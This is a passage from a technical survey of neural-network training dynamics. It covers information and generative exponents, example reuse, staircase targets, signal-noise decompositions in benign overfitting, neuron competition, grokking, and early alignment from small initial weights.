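The count d^(k/2) matches a lower bound for correlational statistical query algorithms, which learn about the target only through averages of y·h(x) for chosen functions h, each with a small error. Gradients of the squared loss fit this description because the label y enters them only as a multiplier. If the errors are about as large as the sampling noise from n examples, the algorithm needs either at least about d^(k/2) examples or exponentially many queries. Applying the bound to gradient descent is a heuristic, because the bound allows worst-case errors and real sampling noise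 is not adversarial.

### Transforming the labels

An algorithm can avoid this lower bound by applying a function to the labels before it looks for correlations. For example, if y = z³ − 3z with z = w*·x, the label has no correlation with z or z² − 1, so its information exponent k is 3. But the average of y²(z² − 1) is 36, so squaring the labels lowers the exponent to 2. The average of y³z is 324, so cubing the labels lowers it to 1.

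In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) define the generative exponent k* as the lowest information exponent obtainable by applying a function to the label. It is never larger than k. They prove that when k* is above 2, efficient algorithms that rely on averages of arbitrary functions of x and y, again with worst-case errors, need about d^(k*/2) examples. They also give an efficient algorithm that matches this bound. An exhaustive search over directions would need only about d examples for any k*.

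For polynomial targets, the generative exponent k* is at most 2, so a high information exponent is not a fundamental obstacle to learning them. Some other targets remain hard, such as z²e^(−z²), whose information and generative exponents are both 4. The same paper constructs smooth targets with any generative exponent.

### Reusing examples

Ordinary training can transform the labels without any preprocessing, simply by using an example twice. For a neuron with activation σ and output weight 1, the first gradient step changes w by η y σ'(w·x)x if the weights are small enough to ignore the network's own output. This changes w·x by about ηd·y σ'(w·x), because |x|² is close to d. At the second step, the slope of the activation is

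σ'(w·x + ηd·y σ'(w·x)).

The second gradient is y times this slope times x. Its Taylor expansion contains y², y³ and higher powers of the label, so the gradient can reflect correlations that y alone does not have.

*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer network trained this way can learn any single-index polynomial from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. For general targets, the number of examples is d^(k*−1) or d, whichever is larger. The procedure trains the input weights before the output weights and uses specially chosen polynomial activations.

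A simulation with ordinary ReLU neurons suggests that the effect doesn't depend on these choices. Lee and colleagues trained 1,024 neurons on the third Hermite polynomial. Repeated gradient descent on a fixed dataset reached a low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. One-pass training did not achieve even weak recovery when the number of examples grew like d².

Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, independently analysed a version that takes two gradient steps on each example before discarding it. They prove that about d(log d)² examples are enough for weak recovery of polynomial targets. Some existing optimisers work similarly. Sharpness-aware minimisation, for example, makes a trial step and then computes a second gradient from the same data.

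### How the learning rate decides which exponent applies

Reusing examples does not always help. Gradient flow on a fixed dataset uses every example continuously, yet the best known upper bounds on the number of examples it needs still depend on the information exponent. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, attribute this to the learning rate. In the expansion above, each extra power of y comes with a factor ηd, so a small first step makes the useful terms negligible.

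For the target z³ − 3z, their formula gives the smaller of d² and d/(ηd)² examples, up to logarithmic factors, where η is the learning rate of the first of the two steps. With d = 10,000, this is 10⁸ examples when η is 10⁻⁶ or less, 10⁶ at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁴ at 10⁻⁴. The theorem does not cover values of η much larger than 1/d.

Tsiolis and colleagues found a similar transition without updating the same weights twice. Their alternating method updates the output weight a, then uses the new value to update w on the same example. Since the first update changes a by η y σ(w·x), the gradient for w contains y². To learn the third Hermite polynomial, the method needs the smaller of d² and d/η² examples, and the transition occurs when η, the output weight's learning rate, is about 1/√d. In a simulation with one neuron and 50 input dimensions, the required number of examples was constant for learning rates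 below a threshold and fell roughly as 1/η² above it.

Raising the learning rate does not change the exponent in ordinary one-pass training of the input weights alone, because each gradient still contains y only as a multiplier. It changes the exponent only when a second update uses the same example.

Label noise can also remove part of the advantage. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that efficient algorithms can need far more data than an exhaustive search when noise is high, even if the generative exponent is favourable. It finds the same obstacle to specialisation in committee machines.

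### A lower bound for standard gradient descent

Until recently, the lower bounds for one-pass training covered only idealised versions of it. The theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues applies to training that uses very small steps and rescales the weights after each one, while the query bounds allow worst-case errors. Query bounds can also be far too pessimistic. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) consider the simple task of finding which one of d binary inputs equals the label. A query bound implies that the number of examples needed grows as a power of d, but stochastic gradient descent on a small, sparsely connected network needs only about log d.

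Barzilai and Shamir instead analyse the actual noise in standard stochastic gradient descent, without rescaling. Each step adds a multiple of the current input to w, so after T steps

w_T = w₀ − η Σ a_t x_t,

where the number a_t depends on the loss at step t. If the a_t were constants, w would follow a random walk with no preferred direction, and its overlap with w* would stay near 1/√d however long it ran. In real training, a_t depends on the current input and on all the earlier ones. Barzilai and Shamir prove that w still behaves much like a random walk as long as the average gradient is small and rare, extreme gradients do not dominate.

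For a two-layer network, they show that the loss stays close to its initial value for about d^(k−1) steps, or about d steps when k = 1. The result allows learning rates up to about 1/√d. When d = 10,000 and k = 3, this limit is 10⁻², compared with 10⁻⁶ in the earlier theory. The result assumes a bounded target and the correlation loss, 1 − y f(x), which removes the interaction between neurons. It also requires a new example at every step, so it doesn't contradict the results on reusing examples.

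Learning can also be slow when the information exponent is low. Barzilai and Shamir consider the target sin(u·x), where u has length √d. Its information exponent is 1, but its linear coefficient is exponentially small in d, so the constant c in the growth equation is tiny. They prove that two-layer networks cannot learn this target in a number of steps polynomial in d.

### Inputs with unequal variances and sequences of inputs

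The count also changes if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (Braun, Minh and Imaizumi, 2025) studies a ReLU neuron trained by standard one-pass gradient descent on Gaussian inputs with any covariance matrix, subject to a few conditions. With the largest variance scaled to 1, the sum of the variances acts as an effective dimension that largely replaces d.

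Suppose that 100 of 10,000 directions have variance 1, that w* is one of them, and that the other 9,900 have variance 0.01. The effective dimension is then 199. If the overlap is weighted by the covariance, its typical starting value is 0.07 rather than 0.01. For k = 3, the upper bound of Braun and colleagues falls from about 10⁸ examples to about 40,000, ignoring constants and a slowly growing factor. This bound requires inputs to vary substantially along w*. If they varied very little along w*, few inputs would reveal it.

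Earlier work found that gradient flow with fixed-length weights can fail on such data unless it uses the covariance explicitly. Standard gradient descent doesn't need this correction. Fixing the length simplifies the mathematics, but here it removes something that standard gradient descent uses.

The single-index theory also extends to a simple attention layer. *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) considers sequences of L Gaussian vectors, called tokens. The target depends on the tokens' projections z₁, …, z_L onto one unknown direction. The attention layer has a single trainable vector, which it uses as both query and key, the two sets of weights that determine how strongly tokens influence each other.

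The sequence information exponent s is the lowest total degree of any product of Hermite polynomials, one for each token, that correlates with the target. It is 1 for z₁ + z₂ and 2 for z₁z₂. One-pass training needs about d examples for s = 1, d(log d)² for s = 2 and d^(s−1) for larger s, where d is the dimension of one token rather than the whole sequence. For many targets, the layer therefore needs about L times fewer examples than a fully connected network.

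Arnaboldi and colleagues also prove that positional encoding, which adds a vector to each token to mark its place, can lower the exponent but never raise it. However, the loss can have local minima that single-index models lack, and training does not always separate information about position from content. The analysis assumes independent tokens and replaces the discrete steps with a differential equation that includes a correction for noise.

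### Parities and staircases

A target may depend on several directions. One example is x₁x₂x₃, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the projections of the input onto three directions. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be a neuron's overlaps with these directions. Each overlap at first grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, so if all three are about equal, they follow the growth equation with p = 3. No single direction or pair of directions correlates with the target, so the neuron has to align with all three together.

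The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ contains the same product but is much easier to learn. The first term makes m₁ grow at a constant rate. The second makes m₂ grow at a rate proportional to m₁, which is no longer small once the neuron has learned the first direction. The third makes m₃ grow at a rate proportional to m₁m₂, which is no longer small once the neuron has learned the first two. Each direction therefore grows with p = 1 once the neuron has learned the earlier ones. Such targets are called staircases.

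Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference with the leap. For targets like those in the table, the leap is the largest number of new directions the network must find at once when the terms are taken in the best possible order. They conjecture that training time grows as d to the power of the leap, or as d² if the leap is 1, up to logarithmic factors. Each step takes about d operations, so the number of one-pass steps is smaller by a factor of d.

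| Target | Leap | Conjectured training time |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | d² |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d³ |

Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks trained with a modified procedure on a class of targets with Gaussian inputs. In their proof, training moves from saddle to saddle and finds new directions at each stage. A plateau can occur here because the next part of the target has no detectable correlation with the gradient until the network has learned the part before it, whereas the plateaus in the previous section came from neurons that were equal, proportional or inactive.

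Arnaboldi, Dandi and their co-authors prove that repeating each gradient step on the same examples makes all polynomial targets that depend on only a few directions learnable from about d(log d)² examples. These targets include x₁x₂x₃ with Gaussian inputs, because the square of the label correlates with x₁² − 1, and likewise for x₂ and x₃, which reveals each direction separately.

Transforming the label does not help with parities, whose labels are products of signs, such as sign(x₁)·sign(x₂)·sign(x₃). The label y is always 1 or −1, so any function of it has the form a + by and cannot create a new correlation. A parity of r signs has generative exponent r. Arnaboldi and colleagues show that a network can still learn some hard functions of this kind if another part of the target lets it find one of the directions first.

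Some algorithms can learn parities easily. With noise-free labels and binary inputs, solving a system of linear equations identifies the relevant inputs from about d examples. Barzilai and Shamir point out that stochastic gradient descent can also learn parities on a network specially designed to carry out this kind of calculation. Their bound does not apply to that network because its gradients are too irregular.

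### Exact zeros, Gaussian inputs and few directions

The information exponent depends on whether Hermite coefficients are exactly zero, which makes it fragile at finite d. Suppose the target and the student's activation are both h₃ + εh₁, the third Hermite polynomial plus a small linear term. The information exponent is 1 for any nonzero ε. At the start of training, dm/dt is about ε² + 3m², so with d = 10,000 the linear term contributes more than the cubic term when ε is above 0.017. By the earlier noise calculation, training then needs about d/ε² examples. With ε = 0.1, the linear term accounts for 1% of the target's variance, and the number of examples needed falls from 10⁸ to about 10⁶. Most functions have an information exponent of 1 or 2, as Barzilai and Shamir note. The extreme waiting times require targets whose lower-order parts cancel almost perfectly.

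The loss reduces to a simple function of the overlap because the inputs are Gaussian. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Rajaraman and Han, 2026) gives an example with other inputs in which the information exponent does not predict how long the search takes. The learner chooses each input, partly along its current weights and partly at random, and all inputs have length 1. For the target z³, whose information exponent is 1 under Gaussian inputs, the initial search takes about d³ rounds. It is slow because z³ is almost flat near zero, where the projections of such inputs initially lie. The information exponent does not reflect this flatness, because it depends on correlations over the whole Gaussian distribution. The d³ figure is not directly comparable with the earlier counts, because Gaussian inputs have length √d.

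The theory also assumes that the number of relevant directions stays fixed while d grows, so it doesn't cover the wide teacher networks that Zhou and colleagues studied. Barzilai and Shamir extend their lower bound to several directions and to deep networks, but only if the gradients remain regular throughout training. For deep networks, d must also be much larger than the square of the first layer's width. With a first layer of 1,000 neurons, the inputs would need far more than a million entries.

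## Bounding the coefficients of each neuron over time

The theory of single-index models follows one overlap and mostly assumes a new example at every step. On a fixed training set, a network can also lower its loss by memorising individual examples, so the analysis has to follow many quantities. Their equations usually can't be solved exactly, but it may be possible to prove upper and lower bounds on each quantity that hold at every step. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen et al., 2022) introduced a version of this approach called the signal–noise decomposition, which later papers have adapted to other problems.

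### Expanding a filter into signal and noise

In their data model, every input has a label y of 1 or −1 and consists of two patches, like two regions of an image. One patch is yμ, where μ is a fixed vector with d entries that serves as the useful pattern, or signal. The other is a Gaussian noise vector ξ, which is perpendicular to μ and unrelated to the label. In high dimensions all the noise vectors have nearly the same length |ξ|, so one signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = |μ|/|ξ|, describes all the inputs.

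The model is a small convolutional network that applies each weight vector w, called a filter, to both patches. It has m filters with output weight fixed at 1/m and m with output weight fixed at −1/m. Let s be the sign of a filter's output weight. The activation is σ(z) = max(0, z)^q with q above 2. Gradient descent minimises the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))), averaged over n training examples.

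Every gradient of a filter is a combination of μ and the n noise vectors in the training set. After t steps, the filter is therefore exactly

w(t) = w(0) + s γ(t) μ/|μ|² + Σ_k ρ_k(t) ξ_k/|ξ_k|²,

where k numbers the training examples. The coefficient γ measures how much of the pattern the filter has learned, and ρ_k measures how strongly it has memorised the noise in example k. All of them start at zero. No approximation is involved, and a similar expansion exists for any two-layer network, because the gradient for a neuron's input weights is always a combination of the training inputs. The data model adds a clear meaning to each coefficient. Since the noise is perpendicular to μ, the filter's response to the pattern is s w·μ = s w(0)·μ + γ. Its response to the noise in example k is w(0)·ξ_k + ρ_k plus small corrections, because two random noise vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

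Substituting the expansion into gradient descent gives

γ(t+1) = γ(t) + (η|μ|²/nm) Σ_k g_k σ'(y_k w·μ),

ρ_k(t+1) = ρ_k(t) + s y_k (η|ξ_k|²/nm) g_k σ'(w·ξ_k),

where η is the learning rate. The loss factor g_k = 1/(1 + e^(y_k f(x_k))) lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the network fits example k better. It has the role that the residual has for the squared loss.

Since g_k and σ' are never negative, γ can only grow. The coefficient ρ_k can only grow if the label of example k matches the sign of the filter, and can only fall if it does not. This helps with proofs, but it does not make the recursions solvable, because each one still contains both difficulties of the original equation of motion, σ' at the filter's current weights and a loss factor that depends on every coefficient of every filter. With m = 10 and n = 100, there are 2,020 coupled recursions.

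### Limits that renew themselves

Cao and colleagues begin the proof by guessing that, over a training run of T steps, no coefficient exceeds 4 ln T and the negative ones stay close to zero. They then prove by induction that if these limits hold up to one step, they also hold at the next.

Once a coefficient ρ_k rises past half of its limit, the network fits example k so well that g_k is tiny. The step that crosses the halfway point can add at most a quarter of the limit, and all the remaining steps together can add at most another quarter, so ρ_k never exceeds the limit. A falling coefficient stops changing once it is negative enough to make w·ξ_k negative, because the activation is then off and σ' is zero.

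Both arguments need the corrections from other noise vectors to be small. There are n corrections, each a coefficient times a number of order 1/√d, so the limits on the coefficients keep the total small when d is much larger than n². While the limits hold, they therefore guarantee the conditions the proof needs to show that they continue to hold.

These limits hold throughout training but are too loose to show what the network learns. The proof therefore relies on the loss factors g_k hardly varying at first. With small starting weights, the output is close to zero and every g_k is close to ½. They stay between 0.27 and 0.73 as long as the output stays between −1 and 1. Replacing the loss factors with constants removes the coupling between filters, so each response follows a simple recursion.

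Let u be a filter's response to the pattern, s w·μ, and let v be its response to the noise in an example whose label matches its sign. If both are positive, then early in training

du/dt ≈ (q|μ|²/2m) g u^(q−1), dv/dt ≈ (q|ξ|²/nm) g v^(q−1),

with time measured as η times the number of steps. Both are the growth equation with p = q. In single-index models the information exponent sets p, whereas here the activation does.

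The signal has the advantage of appearing in every example, while each noise vector appears in only one. About half of the examples, those whose label matches the filter's sign, drive u, so the ratio of the two growth constants is ½n·SNR². The noise has a larger starting value when SNR is below 1, because random weights respond more strongly to a longer vector. For the growth equation, the waiting time is proportional to 1/(c x₀^(p−2)), so

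(waiting time for noise)/(waiting time for signal) ≈ ½n·SNR² × SNR^(q−2) = ½n·SNR^q.

With q = 3 and 1,000 examples, the two times are equal when the SNR is about 0.13. The pattern can therefore be much weaker than the noise and still reach a large coefficient first.

The proof bounds the signal from below and the noise from above instead of solving the simplified recursions. It shows that the signal coefficient of at least one filter of each sign reaches 2 before any noise coefficient grows beyond the scale of its starting response. To keep the algebra simple, the proof uses an exponential lower bound for the signal, which grows faster than that. The looser bound makes the final condition stricter by a logarithmic factor.

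Once a coefficient is of order one, the loss factors begin to change and the comparison is no longer valid. The proof then switches to tracking the squared distance between the weights and a fixed reference point, which is the starting weights plus a large multiple of the pattern. Every step reduces this squared distance by at least an amount proportional to the current loss, minus a small error. Since a squared distance cannot become negative, the sum of the losses over the remaining steps is bounded. A loss factor is never larger than the loss on the same example, so this sum also limits how much more noise the filters can memorise. The noise coefficients therefore stay within twice their bound from the end of the first stage. The argument does not describe the path the weights take.

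### When signal or noise grows first

Overfitting is benign if a network fits its training data almost perfectly and still predicts well on new data. Cao and colleagues prove that, in their model, the boundary between benign and harmful overfitting lies at n·SNR^q of order one, up to logarithmic factors. Above this boundary, gradient descent reaches any chosen training loss ε with a test loss of at most 6ε + e^(−n²). Below it, the training loss still becomes arbitrarily small, but the network fits the noise and its test loss stays at a constant level.

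The name "benign overfitting" describes this result only loosely. The labels contain no errors, so the network can fit all of them by learning the pattern, and above the boundary it memorises almost no noise.

### Competition between neurons

With q = 3, the filters' responses to the pattern follow dx/dt = x² in suitable units of time. Suppose that two filters of the same sign start with responses of 0.02 and 0.01. They then grow as follows:

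| Time | Filter starting at 0.02 | Filter starting at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| 40 | 0.100 | 0.017 |
| 45 | 0.200 | 0.018 |
| 49 | 1.0 | 0.020 |

The difference has grown from twofold to fiftyfold. On its own, the second filter would start to grow rapidly shortly before t = 100. In a network, however, the first filter's output soon reduces the loss factors of the examples that contain the pattern, which slows the second filter's growth before it becomes rapid. The second filter remains near its random starting point after the first has learned the feature.

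As with the quadratic units that Zhang and colleagues studied, a small random difference can therefore decide which neuron learns a feature, especially when the starting weights are small. Random initialization usually gives one filter a clear lead. Of ten independent Gaussian starting values, the largest averages about 1.54 standard deviations and the second largest about 1.00. If the standard deviation is 0.01, a filter that starts at the second value is still at about 0.03 when one that starts at the first reaches 1.

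The coupling does not change how filters of the same sign rank by their response to the pattern. The same sum of loss factors multiplies u² in each of their equations, so under gradient flow 1/u₂ − 1/u₁ stays constant however the loss factors change. The filter that starts with the largest response therefore continues to have the largest, and the starting weights are enough to identify it.

It is much harder to predict when the feature will appear or how large a coefficient will be at a given time. If the starting value in the table were 0.0202 instead of 0.0200, the first filter would be at 1.98 when t = 49, instead of 1.0. A 1% error in the starting value nearly doubles the predicted value, so a useful prediction of the trajectory requires the exact starting weights.

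It is also harder to prove whether signal or noise will become large first than to compare two filters, because the signal and noise equations contain different loss factors, which do not cancel. If the proof only establishes that each g lies between 0.27 and 0.73, the growth constants are uncertain by a factor of 2.7, so a coefficient that starts at 0.01 could overtake one that starts at 0.02. This kind of proof therefore works only when one coefficient has a clear lead, and gives no answer near the boundary between the two outcomes.

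Features can also compete within one neuron. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) considers a neuron whose component α_l along feature l grows as dα_l/dt = μ_l α_l², where μ_l is the strength of that feature. The feature whose strength times starting component is largest takes over the neuron. For a particular heavy-tailed distribution of starting values, the probability that feature l takes over is proportional to μ_l^a, where a is a parameter of the distribution. If a = 2 and there are two features, one twice as strong as the other, 80% of neurons learn the stronger feature and 20% learn the weaker one, so a layer needs an average of five neurons for one to learn the weaker feature.

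When features differ enough in strength, every neuron may learn the same one. Wen and Li, in *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, prove this for two neurons with cubic activations and data with one strong and one weak feature. Their network trains without labels, by making its outputs agree on two altered versions of the same input. Adding a trainable layer that mixes the two neurons' outputs couples the neurons and makes them learn different features. One neuron can then supply the strong feature to the other's output, which speeds up the other neuron's learning of the weak feature.

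### ReLU neurons and wrong labels

The competition requires q > 2. A ReLU neuron has a slope of 1 whenever it is active, so its growth does not speed up as its response grows, and no filter grows far larger than the others. Kou, Chen and colleagues therefore needed a different comparison in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). They also made the problem harder by flipping each label with probability p and no longer requiring the noise to be perpendicular to the pattern.

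Kou and colleagues follow a ratio within every filter instead of following the leading filter. In one step, the signal coefficient γ grows by |μ|² times a sum of loss factors, and the total of the growing noise coefficients increases by about |ξ|² times a similar sum. Their ratio therefore stays of order SNR² throughout training. This argument requires the noise vectors to keep activating enough filters. They prove that if the noise in an example activates a filter whose sign matches the example's label, it keeps activating that filter.

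Examples with flipped labels push γ in the wrong direction, and they could outweigh the correctly labelled majority if their loss factors became much larger than the rest. This does not happen because an example that the network fits less well has a larger loss factor, so its noise coefficients grow faster and the network comes to fit it about as well as the others. Kou and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two loss factors stays below a constant. The constant may be large, so the theorem also requires p to be small.

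Under these conditions, the training loss becomes arbitrarily small, so the network fits even the wrong labels. If n·d·SNR⁴ is above a constant, the test error is close to p, the lowest possible. If n·d·SNR⁴ is below another constant, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

A rough calculation explains this threshold. To fit the training set, the network memorises noise until the coefficients ρ_k are of order one. A filter's signal coefficient is then about n·SNR². On a new example, each memorised noise vector contributes a random amount of order 1/√d, and n such contributions add up to about √(n/d). The signal is larger when n·SNR² exceeds √(n/d), or equivalently when n·d·SNR⁴ exceeds 1. In this model the network memorises a lot of noise, but a high input dimension limits the noise's effect on new predictions.

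The network of Cao and colleagues predicts well only if the signal outgrows the noise during training, whereas in the ReLU network both grow together and the signal only has to be stronger on new data.

In one simulation, Kou and colleagues used n = 20 training examples, d = 100, a pattern of length 5, noise with a standard deviation of 1 per entry and 10% wrong labels. The test error reached 10%, the best possible, while the training loss went to zero. The theorem does not cover this run, because it requires d to be well above n², which is 400 here. The same behaviour seems to occur outside the conditions of the proof.

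### Learning from a weaker network's labels

A strong model trained on labels from a weaker one can outperform it, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) uses the signal–noise decomposition to explain how this can happen when the weak model is a linear convolutional network and the strong model is a two-layer ReLU convolutional network.

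Each input has three patches, two with signals and one with noise. Easy signals have a fixed sign for each label. Hard signals appear with either sign, so a linear model cannot use them. On inputs with only hard signals, the weak model is right half the time. On inputs with one easy and one hard signal, it predicts the correct label from the easy signal. The strong model can then learn the hard signal from these correctly labelled inputs, since different ReLU filters can respond to its two signs.

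When data are scarce, the strong model fits all the weak model's labels, including the wrong ones. The result then depends on

n·p_b²·|ν|⁴·d/|ξ|⁴,

where p_b is the fraction of mixed inputs and ν is a hard signal. This is the threshold of Kou and colleagues with the mixed inputs as the useful data. Above a constant, the strong model learns the hard signals and its test error is low. Below another constant, its error on inputs with only hard signals is at least 12%.

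When data are abundant, the filters learn the signals faster than they memorise noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at an early point in training, the strong model predicts the true label of every training example, even where the weak model's label was wrong. In simulations, further training made the strong model worse again. They did not prove this, but they suggest that it happens because the loss factors of the correctly labelled examples shrink first, so the mislabelled examples dominate the gradient. If so, the balance that protects the network in Kou and colleagues' analysis would fail here.

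The simulations used 2,000 dimensions and a weak model with 85.1% accuracy. With 75 examples, the strong model fitted the labels perfectly but did no better than the weak model on new data. It did better with 2,000 examples, and with 20,000 it was nearly perfect early in training and then declined. The threshold quantity is about 0.5 for 75 examples and 13.5 for 2,000. This agrees with the theory, but the theory can't be tested precisely because it gives no explicit constants. The theorems also require d to exceed the square of the number of examples used to train the weak model, which was 5,000 here, so d would have to be above 25 million.

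Oh and colleagues also ran tests on images of handwritten digits, dimming some digits and replacing the borders with noise. The strong model's average accuracy was 84.6% with 500 examples, peaked at 88.5% with 1,500 and fell to 86.6% with 2,500, while the weak model's stayed near 86%. The rise and fall match the theory, but the evidence is weak because the standard deviations over five runs were mostly between one and four percentage points.

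### When neurons can be treated separately

In the proofs above, coupling matters little at first because the outputs are small. Tian argues that neurons can also learn independently after the network has fitted its training data. Tian studies grokking, in which a network fits the training set early but starts to predict well on new data only much later. The analysis covers two-layer networks trained on the squared loss with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, and divides training into three stages.

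1. **Lazy learning.** The hidden features are still random, and the gradient that reaches them is mostly noise. The output layer learns to fit the training targets from these features.
2. **Independent feature learning.** Weight decay prevents a perfect fit, so a small residual remains. It sends a useful gradient to each hidden neuron, and the neurons begin to learn without affecting one another.
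3. **Interactive feature learning.** The neurons' features become related to one another, and the coupling returns.

The second stage relies on two approximations. If the hidden layer's responses to different examples are nearly uncorrelated, the residual is a small fixed fraction of the target. If the responses of different neurons are also nearly uncorrelated, each neuron's output weights depend only on how well that neuron's own response matches the target. The gradient for a neuron then contains no information about the others. Each neuron climbs its own energy function,

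E(w) = ½|Yᵀσ(Xw)|²,

where X contains the inputs, Y contains the targets with their mean removed, and σ(Xw) lists the neuron's responses to all the examples. The learned features are the local maxima of E, and a neuron's random start determines which of them it reaches.

Without weight decay, a wide enough network can fit the training data exactly with its random features, so the residual is zero and the second stage never starts. Tian notes, however, that features might still form while the output layer is being fitted. The width has to be in an intermediate range because each neuron's gradient vanishes as the width goes to infinity.

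Tian tested this on addition modulo 71, with 2,048 hidden neurons and 2,016 training examples. The network grokked with weight decay but not without it. The matrices of correlations between neurons and between examples stayed diagonal to within 8% throughout training. This supports independent learning but is not a strict test, because the gradient contains the inverses of these matrices (with a small term added for weight decay). Each matrix has about 2,000 rows, so many small off-diagonal entries can together have a large effect on its inverse. The theory also assumes that every pair of inputs has the same inner product, which is only approximately true for this task.

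Tian can partly describe how the approximations fail in the third stage. When two neurons have similar responses, a new term in the gradient pushes them apart. For quadratic activations on this kind of arithmetic task, once the network has learned some of the features, the energy function keeps local maxima only at the missing ones, so the coupling directs neurons towards those. The theorem describes the new energy function but not the paths the neurons take during the change.

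Coupling can be ignored while the residual stays nearly proportional to the target and the neurons have little in common. Cao and colleagues prove how long a similar period lasts in their model. For grokking, Tian relies on measurements to show that the approximation still holds after the weights have moved away from their random initial values.

### Restrictions on the data, the network and the step size

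An analyst has to know in advance which part of an input is signal to write the expansion. Real images do not come with this information, so Oh and colleagues altered theirs. If useful patterns overlap, the expansion still exists, but learning one pattern changes the filter's response to another, so the coefficients no longer have separate meanings.

The proofs also need a very high input dimension d to make the noise vectors almost perpendicular. For q = 3, Cao and colleagues require d to be at least of order m⁴n⁴, up to logarithmic factors. With 10 filters of each sign and 100 examples, this is about 10¹². The ReLU analysis lowers the requirement to about n², or 10,000 in the same example, but it also needs n·SNR² to be small. CIFAR-10's input dimension is far below both bounds, since it has 50,000 training images with only 3,072 numbers each.

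The comparisons between coefficients also assume that gradient descent moves smoothly, in small steps. A larger learning rate can reverse the conclusion. *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Lu, Wu et al., 2024) shows this using data with a weak pattern in every example and a strong pattern in most. In the simplest case, a single example contains both patterns. With a small learning rate, the network fits that example using the strong pattern, and its response to the weak one stays at its starting scale.

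With a large learning rate, the output keeps jumping above and below the target. The response to the strong pattern changes at each step by an amount proportional to the error times the response itself. Overshoots happen when the response is large, so a small overshoot cancels the effect of a larger undershoot. For the response to stay bounded, the undershoots must add up to more than the overshoots. The weak pattern therefore receives a net push in the right direction, and its coefficient grows to order one. The theorem assumes that the oscillation stays at or above a minimum size.

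Most of these results concern networks with one hidden layer, and those based on the decomposition also keep the output weights fixed. Both Cao and colleagues and Kou and colleagues leave deeper networks to future work. In a deeper network, the input to the second hidden layer changes as the first layer learns, so there are no fixed signal and noise vectors in which to expand the second layer's weights. Tian sketches an extension in which the lowest layer learns first and each later layer starts once its input is meaningful, but leaves a detailed analysis of how the layers interact to future work.

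## Starting from very small weights

The proofs in the previous section treat the loss factors as constants while the network's output is close to zero. This period lasts longer when the starting weights are smaller, so many theorists study the limit as these weights go to zero. If every weight vector in a two-layer network has length ε, each neuron contributes only about ε² to the output. The residual is then almost equal to the target, and the neurons barely affect one another. The weights also take a long time to grow, so each neuron can turn towards a definite direction while they are still small.

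### Directions settle before the weights grow

With the residual replaced by y, the equations of motion for a ReLU neuron become

dw/dt = a D(w), da/dt = w·D(w), with D(w) = E[y σ'(w·x) x].

The vector D(w) depends on w only through the neuron's activation pattern. For a neuron with a positive output weight, let v = w/a. The quotient rule gives

dv/dt = D(v) − (v·D(v)) v.

The size of the weights cancels, so a neuron whose weights start a thousand times smaller changes direction just as fast. Its output weight obeys da/dt = (v·D(v)) a, which gives exponential growth at best. The time it takes to reach order one therefore increases as the logarithm of 1/a(0), where a(0) is the initial output weight.

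Suppose a neuron starts with a = |w| = 10⁻⁶ and w at right angles to D, and suppose D has length 1 and does not change. The cosine of the angle between w and D is then tanh t, and a is 10⁻⁶ cosh t. At t = 3, w is within 6 degrees of D, but a is only about 10⁻⁵. a reaches order one at about t = 14.5.

Since D is the gradient of

G(w) = E[y σ(w·x)],

a neuron with a positive output weight climbs G over the vectors of a fixed length, and a neuron with a negative output weight descends it. G measures how strongly the neuron's output correlates with the target. For ReLU it is linear in w wherever the activation pattern is constant, so each pattern contains at most one direction in which a neuron can settle. The usual number is much smaller than the number of patterns. Most of the papers that follow such a network through its whole training consider data with only one or two of these directions.

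Boursier and Flammarion turn this argument into a theorem for finite starting weights, which they draw at scale λ/√m for a network with m neurons. By a time proportional to ln(1/λ), every neuron covered by the theorem either has nearly settled at a local maximum or minimum of G or is inactive on all the examples and never moves again. The theorem assumes that G has no saddle points, since neurons could stay near them for a long time. It also leaves out neurons that start almost exactly opposite to D, because they turn very slowly at first. The proof has to show that the network's small but non-zero output never changes a settled neuron's activation pattern.

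### How alignment can trap training

After alignment, the network may have lost directions that it needs later. Boursier and Flammarion prove this for a family of three-example datasets. In one of them, the inputs are the numbers −0.9, 0 and 0.9, and the targets are 1, 0.1 and 1. Each neuron has a bias, and two ReLU neurons can fit these points exactly, one sloping up to the left and the other up to the right.

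For this dataset, G has a single maximum, at the neuron whose output is the same for all three inputs. Every neuron with a positive output weight that is active on at least one example turns towards this maximum. Neurons with negative output weights shrink, because all the targets are positive. The remaining neurons are active on all three examples and act together as one linear neuron. They grow until they reach the best linear fit, the constant 0.7, and the loss stops falling at 27% of its initial value.

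The residuals there are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A new neuron with a negative output weight could lower the output in the middle, but it could never reduce the loss, because a ReLU neuron's output in the middle is never larger than the average of its outputs at the two ends. A neuron with a positive output weight that was active at only one end would reduce the loss, but alignment has removed all such neurons.

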